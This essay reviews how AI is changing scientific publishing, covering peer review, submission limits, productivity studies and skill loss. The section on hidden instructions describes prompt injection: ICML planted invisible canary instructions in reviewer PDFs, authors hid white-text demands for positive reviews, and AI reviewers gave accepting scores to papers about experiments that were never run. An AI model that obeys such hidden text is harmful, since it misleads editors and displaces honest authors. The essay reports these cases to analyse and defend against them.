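Others agree with Zhao that the fault lies in how universities reward academics. The editors of *Learning, Media and Technology*, who expect more than 2,000 submissions this year, proposed remedies aimed at individual authors. Belshaw (2026), in *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles*, calls this "punching down" and would rather the editors had criticized publishers and the pressure to publish. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, makes a similar point about medical schools in 蕃新聞's *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊* (2026).

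The two explanations are compatible. The pressure to publish explains why people want to submit so many papers, but it is decades old and can't by itself explain why arXiv's growth accelerated so sharply after 2024. Changing what universities reward would probably do more good in the long run, but it would not help an editor who has 1,100 papers to handle this month.

### Reviews written by AI

Referees use AI too. The detection company Pangram estimated that AI had fully written 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026. The best evidence comes from ICML 2026, where Kim and colleagues ran a randomized experiment. Some reviewers could not use language models, while the rest could use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

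Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted at least one forbidden use. Pangram's detector suggests that more did so, since it classed only 52% of reviews written under the ban as human. But detectors often label reviews as AI-written when a person wrote them and AI only polished them, and the 1,486 survey respondents may not be typical, so the true rate is uncertain.

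The policy made almost no difference to the outcome. Under the ban, 27.0% of papers were accepted, compared with 26.5% under the looser policy, and the average scores were nearly identical. Reviews under the looser policy were 5.5–7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly better. These results are reassuring about limited assistance, but they don't show that handing the whole judgement to a model is harmless, because neither policy allowed that.

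To enforce the ban, ICML hid instructions in the PDFs it sent to reviewers. A person could not see them, but they told any language model given the file to include two unusual phrases in its review. The organizers drew the phrases at random from a very long list, so a chance match was practically impossible. They caught several hundred reviews and rejected 497 papers written by the reviewers responsible. This method leads to far fewer false accusations than a detector, but it misses anyone who deletes the phrases or gives the model only part of the paper.

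Journals can be less strict. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, reports that three reputable journals sent him manuscripts he considered largely or substantially AI-written, with missing or incomplete disclosures. He told the editors, who said they would not act on it. He judged the manuscripts by their style, which is not proof, but his experience shows that a disclosure rule achieves little if editors don't enforce it.

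### Hidden instructions and other tricks

Authors had used the same trick first. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints, from 14 institutions in eight countries, with messages hidden in white text or tiny type, such as an order to give only a positive review. One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers, but a hidden message could catch them without asking for a positive review.

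Very few cases are known, and a journal can catch the crudest ones by comparing the text a program extracts from the file with what a person sees on the page. The possible damage is greater than the few known cases suggest. In 2024 Rui Ye and colleagues estimated that manipulating 5% of the reviews at a conference could push 12% of the papers out of the top 30%, displacing authors who had done nothing wrong.

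An AI reviewer can also be fooled without hidden text. In 2025 Fengqing Jiang and colleagues had an agent write papers about experiments that nobody had run, then gave them to AI reviewers. The reviewers often noted doubts about a paper's integrity and still gave it a score high enough for acceptance. Those models are now old, but *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) indicates that the weakness remained in July 2026. An editor who uses an AI review should therefore read its criticisms and ignore its score.

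### Where AI makes checking better

AI works better as an assistant to the referee. At ICLR 2025, James Zou's team at Stanford ran a randomized trial on more than 20,000 reviews. A model read each review in the treatment group and privately suggested improvements to the reviewer, such as making a vague criticism specific enough for the authors to act on, but it never changed the review. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, adding 80 words on average. People who compared the versions without knowing which was which found the revised reviews more informative. The trial is good evidence that the suggestions made reviews clearer, but weaker evidence that they helped referees catch more errors.

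Reviewers most need help catching errors. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a deliberately inserted flaw. GPT-4, now an old model, could find some flaws of this kind.

Language models can catch errors that peer reviewers miss. In 2024 a paper on black plastic kitchen utensils calculated a safe daily limit for a toxic flame retardant by multiplying 7,000 nanograms per kilogram by 60 kilograms of body weight. It gave the answer as 42,000 nanograms instead of 420,000, which made an ordinary exposure look close to the limit. The paper passed peer review and alarmed people around the world. A language model finds the mistake easily, and volunteers founded the Black Spatula Project to look for similar errors in other papers.

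The accuracy of these tools varies widely:

- **Known serious errors.** In 2025 Guijin Son and colleagues tested models on 83 papers with 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model found 21% of them, and only 6% of its reports matched a known error.
- **A public error-finding website.** The researcher Nick Brown checked 40 papers that YesNoError had flagged in early 2025 and found 14 false alarms (35%).
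- **Published AI papers.** Federico Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas. Experts checked 316 reports and confirmed 263 of them (83%).

These tests are not directly comparable. Son's test counted any report as false if it didn't match an error already on record, even if the model had found a new one. Bianchi's test included many small mistakes that don't affect a paper's conclusions. Still, one false alarm in six is low enough for the tool to be useful.

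The figures also give a rough idea of the extra work that worries Thorp. Bianchi's tool reported an average of 5.9 mistakes per NeurIPS 2025 paper, and NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) lists 5,290 accepted papers, which makes about 31,000 reported mistakes. If each takes ten minutes to check, checking them all would take 5,200 hours, or about 4% of the time needed for three two-hour reviews of every submission. Thorp is right that the checks add work, but this one looks worth the time. Authors could also run the tool before they submit, which would move most of the work to the people who know the paper best.

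### What each remedy costs honest authors

Most conferences and archives have instead tried to reduce the number of papers. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated several such limits and found that they save little reviewing time. ICLR's 2027 cap of 20 papers per author would have affected fewer than 0.2% of the previous year's authors. Another ICLR rule limits people who have never published at a major venue to one submission without a qualified reviewer among its authors. In the simulation, this rule saves about 4% of reviewing hours. Authors from the latest cycle lead 76% of the papers it blocks, although they make up 29% of all authors and their papers are about as good as anyone's. A cap of two papers per author would save 24% of reviewing hours but keep out about 6% of the best papers.

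arXiv's cap took effect on 1 October. According to Gault (2026), arXiv blames a small group of authors who submit many poor papers and delay everyone else's by days or weeks. Submissions nevertheless set a record that month. One month proves little, but if a few prolific people were the main cause, the cap should have reduced the total. The limit also applies only to the person who submits, so co-authors can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

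| Response | What it costs honest authors | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Caps per author (20 at ICLR; two a month at arXiv) | Nothing for most; a delay for the most productive | Prolific authors without co-authors to submit for them |
| Endorsement of first-time arXiv authors | The effort of finding an established author to vouch for them | Newcomers outside universities and professional networks |
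| Submission fees | Money, even for a good paper | Authors without grants, unless the fee is waived |
| arXiv's limits on computer science review articles | Months of waiting for a journal or conference to accept the article first | Authors of surveys that would soon be out of date |
| Six applications a year at the US National Institutes of Health | Nothing for most | Lead researchers on many joint projects |
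| Automatic screening | Time spent answering false alarms | Authors whose legitimate work resembles mass-produced papers |
| Bans and rejections for unchecked AI output | Time spent checking co-authors' work | Careless authors, and sometimes their innocent co-authors |

arXiv introduced the endorsement rule in January 2026 because an academic email address no longer kept out fraudulent papers, Library Learning Space (2026) reports. It is probably the hardest of these rules on outsiders, who may have good work but nobody to vouch for it. The health institutes had a clearer reason for their cap, since one researcher had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round.

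Fees discourage mass submission without requiring anyone to judge the author. But *The productivity shock coming to academic publishing* (2026) points out that a journal that charges for each submission could profit from AI spam, and so have less reason to discourage it. A conference can avoid some of this by making an author's first paper free and spending the income on reviewers. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) makes a related proposal, that reviewers earn credits for their work.

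Screening can block a lot of weak work. The publisher Frontiers rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts in a year because they were simple queries of public data. Over 3,000 of them used the US health survey behind so many formulaic papers. Frontiers now requires such studies to include a new experiment or data from the researchers' own institution. This stops the paper mills, but it also excludes careful statisticians who have no laboratory.

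When the evidence is clear, penalties put most of the burden on the people at fault. CERN Courier reports that arXiv finds suspect papers through an algorithm and readers' complaints. But its bans can't stop large numbers of papers whose authors deleted the obvious traces of AI use.

Arbuzov and colleagues would rather change how conferences judge papers. In their design, an AI check screens out the worst fifth of submissions. Each remaining paper gets a short summary in a fixed format, and 20 authors of other papers each rank it in a set of ten, which takes about an hour per set. Only the top 30% of submissions receive three full reviews. In their simulation, this design takes 3.4 expert hours per submission instead of 6. It also accepts 95.5% of the papers that belong between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% under the current system.

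The simulation assumes that ranking a summary is as informative as a full review. The design still beats the current system even if the rankings are three times as noisy, but the model leaves out authors who exaggerate. Reviewers would catch a finalist whose summary exaggerates when they read the full paper, but by then it may have taken the place of a paper with an honest summary that nobody read in full.

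## Measuring the effect on science as a whole

Counting submissions doesn't tell editors whether science is better off. Nobody can observe the science that people would have done without AI, so the largest studies compare scientists who use AI with those who don't, or the same scientists before and after they start using it, though both comparisons can mislead.

### More papers per author

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints that appeared on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024. To build a detector of AI-written text, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared the words used in the originals and the rewrites. They counted an author as an AI user from the first month in which the detector flagged one of that author's abstracts. After that, AI users'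 output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, relative to similar authors with no flagged abstracts.

The team also measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length, and used publication in a journal or conference by June 2024 as a rough sign of quality. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no sign of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to the conference ICLR showed the same reversal. This is good evidence that elaborate prose no longer indicates careful work. It is weaker evidence that AI made the research worse, because researchers with thin results may be more inclined to use a model to make them look impressive.

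Kusumegi and colleagues warn that they have not shown causation. Authors choose whether to use AI, the detector misses heavily edited text, and the date when an author appears to start using AI may depend on how much they are publishing. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) show in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that this last problem alone could produce the whole pattern.

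Suppose the detector flags 30% of papers at random. An author who posts one paper in a month has a 30% chance of a flag, and one who posts four has a 76% chance, so authors tend to get their first flag, and appear to start using AI, in busy months. The month before the first flag contains no flagged papers by definition, so it was probably a quiet one. If an author's output varies randomly around one paper a month, the average for that earlier month is 0.7. Afterwards output returns to its usual average of 1, which looks like a 43% increase even though the author's underlying rate hasn't changed.

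Renault and colleagues repeated the arXiv analysis and got an average increase of about 43%. They then replaced the detector with flags that had nothing to do with AI. Random flags produced an increase of about 35%, and flagging abstracts that contained "data", "paper" or "find" produced 45%. When they ran the original detector on a period before ChatGPT existed, they still got a 12% increase. They claim only that this method can't reveal an effect of AI on output, not that there is none. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reviews several other studies of AI and output and likewise concludes that they have not established how much of the relationship is causal.

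Output could also rise while quality falls. *科学家使用大型语言模型将“做得更多，质量更差”* (李, 2026) reports that the biologist Carl Bergstrom and his co-authors modelled this with a theory of how animals look for food. An animal leaves a berry bush sooner if the next bush is close. Similarly, a scientist who can start and write up projects faster has less reason to spend another month improving the current one. The model assumes that AI is cheap, fast and accurate, so the lower quality comes entirely from the pressure to publish. The economist Joshua Gans replies that less polish may be a reasonable trade for more results.

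### Nine in ten biomedical papers

In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) used the full text of 1.19 million open-access articles to estimate how many papers were written with help from AI. They tracked 379 words that became unusually common after ChatGPT appeared, such as "delves" and "potential". For each word, they extended the trend from 2018–2022 to predict how often it would have appeared without AI.

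By that trend, the word "these" should have appeared in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, AI must have helped with at least 25% of all abstracts, because the extra 17 points came from the 67% that would otherwise have lacked it (0.17/0.67 = 0.25). Many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain "these", so the true share is higher. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted texts that contained at least one word from a large set. If nearly every AI-assisted text contains one of those words, the minimum is a good estimate of the true share. For full papers, the minimum reached 89% in December 2025.

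A paper counts towards the 89% even if a model only polished one paragraph. In passages of equal length, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. The method also assumes that earlier trends in word use would have continued, although people may have picked up the words that AI overuses or learned to avoid them. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) adds that the excess of such words has been shrinking, so a method that assumes a constant excess cannot separate changes in AI use from changes in how detectable it is.

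If the 89% figure is roughly right, few non-users are left for studies to compare with AI users. Those who remain will be increasingly unusual, so the comparison will become less informative every year.

### Successful individuals, narrower topics

The best-known evidence of a conflict between scientists' interests and those of science comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* published in January 2026. The team trained a language model to recognize papers that use AI methods and ran it on 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became team leaders 1.37 years earlier.

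To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues converted each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space where similar papers lie close together. In equal-sized samples, AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many people work on the same popular topic without building on one another's work. AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, while a topic's popularity and funding made little difference.

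Most of these papers used older kinds of machine learning, so the results are only preliminary evidence about chatbots and agents. The 4.63% compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. Adding them can't reduce the number of topics that science covers unless scientists abandon other topics to write them.

The career advantages may be partly an artefact of the study's definition of AI users, which included anyone with at least one AI paper. If a random 0.75% of papers involved AI, someone with 100 papers would have a 53% chance of qualifying, compared with 4% for someone with five. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage persisted among people with similar early careers, which reduces this concern, but they acknowledge that they "cannot fully identify the causal linkage".

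Other researchers have found the same concentration. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, analysed 227 million works from the same database. In most fields, the share of works on the five most common topics was about 20 percentage points higher among works that used AI. But *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI were 16 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth for unusual combinations of earlier knowledge. Both findings can be true, because a thousand papers could each be the first to apply image recognition to a particular medical question, yet all rely on the same few collections of scans.

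### Feeling faster and being faster

Liao and colleagues found that 98% of the scientists they surveyed who use ChatGPT expect it to speed up discovery in their field. Such impressions can be unreliable. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on their own open-source projects and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

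The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so that slowdown is now history. METR's later experiments all point towards a speed-up:

| When | Comparison | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | AI or no AI | 19% more time | 2% to 39% more |
| From August 2025, returning programmers | AI or no AI | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
| From August 2025, new programmers | AI or no AI | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |
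| Published November 2026 | Newer or older AI model | About 1.8 times as fast | |

METR considers the figures from the second trial unreliable and probably too low. According to METR (2026), 30–50% of the programmers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose that AI halves the time for 40 of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the others, which saves 20% of the total time. If programmers hold back 20 of those 40 tasks, the measured saving will be only 12.5%.

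In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all tried to make the same model-training program run faster. Those randomly assigned Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those assigned the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the experiment shows how much better the newer model was but not how much either model helped.

People may also save time on work that isn't worth much. For instance, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, but that the project hardly needs. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but said the value of their work had increased by between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains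 than any other group.

AI companies' own research may be speeding up the most, but it is hard to check. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an 11-week investigation in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

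### The MIT paper

For a few months, one paper seemed to have settled whether AI increases discovery. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a large company that had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials. He reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The company had supposedly introduced the tool to teams in random order, which would have kept keen or talented scientists from choosing to get it first. Two leading MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work, and newspapers reported it widely.

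In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science asked the two economists how the tool worked and whether the data were real. They could not resolve the doubts and took them to MIT. On 16 May MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked that the paper be withdrawn from arXiv and from the journal considering it. Toner-Rodgers had left MIT by then. The university cited privacy rules and did not publish details of its review.

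The paper's collapse removed what had looked like the best evidence that AI increases discovery, though it doesn't show that AI fails to do so. People find randomized comparisons persuasive because they rule out many other explanations, and this one persuaded experts who couldn't check whether the experiment had taken place. Outsiders also can't check the redacted evidence on Anthropic, although METR at least saw that evidence and disclosed the redactions.

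### Understanding and skill

Today's productivity is a poor guide to the future if using AI makes people worse at noticing its mistakes. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argued that AI can lead scientists to believe they understand more than they do. They described three such illusions:

- **Explanatory depth.** A scientist with an accurate model or a fluent explanation believes that they understand the phenomenon, although they could not explain it without the tool.
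- **Exploratory breadth.** A field believes that it is exploring every plausible hypothesis when it is exploring only those that AI can test.
- **Objectivity.** Scientists treat AI as having no point of view, although its answers depend on its training data and on choices its developers made.

Scientists have always relied on things they don't fully understand. A chemist, for example, can use a spectrometer without being able to build one. Messeri and Crockett are more worried about a whole field relying on the same kind of tool, because then few people approach a question in any other way.

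*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) models the danger that AI adds errors shared by many studies. Each study's error has a random part, which averages out over many studies, and a shared part, which doesn't. If single studies have a typical random error of 10 and a shared error of 3, averaging 100 of them reduces the random error to 1 but leaves the shared error at 3. In the model, using more AI produces more studies but also increases the shared error, so a field learns most with an intermediate amount of AI. The best amount depends on assumed values that nobody has measured.

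Most experiments on how AI use affects skill involve people outside science. In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those given an AI assistant averaged 50% on a later test without it, compared with 67% for those who had worked alone. They also hadn't finished the learning task significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill people most need when supervising AI.

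The tool's design also matters. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different ways to practise mathematics. Students with ordinary access to GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results even more and did not significantly lower exam scores.

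Experienced professionals may lose skills as well. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help detect growths during colonoscopies. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 of the procedures. In examinations without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomized, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

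The closest evidence about scientists concerns the writing that students now delegate to AI. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) examined nearly all US doctoral dissertations in science and engineering from 2019 to 2026. They detected AI writing in none of the dissertations from before 2023 and in 29% of those from 2026. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any AI use. Graduates who had used AI were less likely to go into academic research than others from the same programme and year. This does not show that AI made them worse researchers, because students who already planned to leave academia had less reason to work hard on their prose.

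### What science has gained

AI's most convincing contributions to science are results that people have checked independently. In mathematics, anyone can confirm the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in minutes. AlphaFold predicted protein shapes in a blind competition in 2020, and the organizers compared its predictions with laboratory structures that were not yet public. The AlphaFold database now covers more than 200 million proteins. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began issuing AI forecasts alongside its conventional ones in February 2025 and reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures. Meteorologists can compare the forecasts with the actual weather every day.

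Medicine moves more slowly because treatments have to be tested in patients. In 2025 the company Insilico Medicine published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease. AI had helped to choose both the drug molecule and the protein it acts on. Over 12 weeks, average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in those on a placebo. The trial had only 71 patients, so a larger one might not show the same benefit. Blekhman, a sceptic about faster science, describes Robin, an AI system that identified a candidate treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin did in hours the reading and analysis that would normally take a team weeks or months, but the candidate would still have to go through trials for that disease.

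AI speeds up whole projects much less than it speeds up single tasks. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% of the scientists in the Google survey said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments, and that 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. If experiments take 60% of a project's time and AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the project takes 64% as long as before. That would still be a large improvement by the standards of most new tools.

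A backlog of ideas can be useful, since a laboratory with 50 ideas can test the best five, but only if it can identify them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and funders. Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientists reported a shift towards safer questions, which would reduce the benefit of having more ideas to choose from.

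The clearest social benefit is for people who don't write in their first language. In a 2023 survey of environmental scientists, Tatsuya Amano and colleagues found that non-native English speakers were about 2.5 times as likely as native speakers to report that a journal had rejected a paper because of its English. AI can do most of the language editing that these researchers used to pay for or go without. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of 2025 papers from countries where most people don't speak English natively involved AI, compared with 37% from English-speaking countries. The vocabulary of the two groups has become very similar.

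In the study by Kusumegi and colleagues, researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions had the largest apparent gains in output, 89% on bioRxiv. Researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries had apparent gains of 24% to 46%, depending on the archive. The flaw that Renault and colleagues identified makes all these figures doubtful. It could also distort the comparison between groups, because a group whose papers the detector flags more often will show a larger false increase.

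AI can make papers easier to write without making them easier to read. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, examined 21.4 million abstracts and found that in 2024 vocabulary became sharply more complex while sentence structure became simpler. They think this may make science harder for the public to follow.

AI may also broaden what scientists read. Kusumegi and colleagues compared visitors who reached arXiv through Bing with those who came through Google. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to Bing in February 2023, Bing users opened books 26% more often, and they also opened newer and less-cited papers. This comparison doesn't depend on detecting AI writing, although people who like AI may have switched to Bing. The team also found that researchers who used AI cited slightly newer and less prominent work. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists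 to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) notes that the team counted only citations it could confirm as real.

### Signs of a net loss

If AI were doing science more harm than good, fewer published findings would replicate. The usual baseline is the 36% replication rate from the 2015 psychology project, a figure that *Dead Science Walking* (2026) uses to argue that AI systems learn from an already biased literature. No project of that size seems to have compared AI-assisted papers with others, and such a comparison would have to be larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the replication rate from 50% to 40%, researchers would need to repeat about 390 AI-assisted studies and 390 others.

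Castro-Torres and colleagues found that research using AI methods had higher retraction rates in every field of social science and the humanities, and in almost every field of health science. In dentistry, 0.92 per 1,000 works using AI methods were retracted, compared with 0.44 per 1,000 works using other methods. The gap was far larger in education. In computer science and most of engineering and the physical sciences, AI-based work did not have the highest rate.

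These figures give reason for concern about AI in fields that borrow it, but they don't show that AI caused the faults. The comparison accounted for a work's type, year and language but not its journal. In 2023 the publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 papers, many from special issues that paper mills had exploited, and machine learning was a popular subject in those issues. Retractions also depend on how hard editors look for problems, so a rise can mean that editors are checking more carefully. Retractions usually come years after publication, so data up to 2024 reveal little about papers written with recent models.

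AI could shorten or lengthen the time it takes to correct an error. It can find mistakes that referees missed, and OpenAI withdrew three faulty manuscripts within a day. But publishers had not acted on 98% of the biomedical papers in which Maxim Topaz's team found fabricated references. Models can also keep a withdrawn result in circulation. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three models without web access and found that they rarely identified retracted articles, even famous ones. A model trained in early 2025 on text about Toner-Rodgers's paper may still recommend it. Models that search the web can check whether a paper has been retracted if someone asks them to.

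Finally, useful results should turn up in later work. The crudest measure of this is citations, and Hao and colleagues found that papers that use AI receive almost twice as many a year as other papers. But a citation may be only a passing mention, and papers that cite the same AI work are more weakly linked to one another, which suggests that researchers build on that work less than its citation totals imply. A better count would separate papers that use a result in their own analysis from those that only mention it in the introduction. Language models could now sort millions of citations this way, if people checked a sample of the labels in every field.
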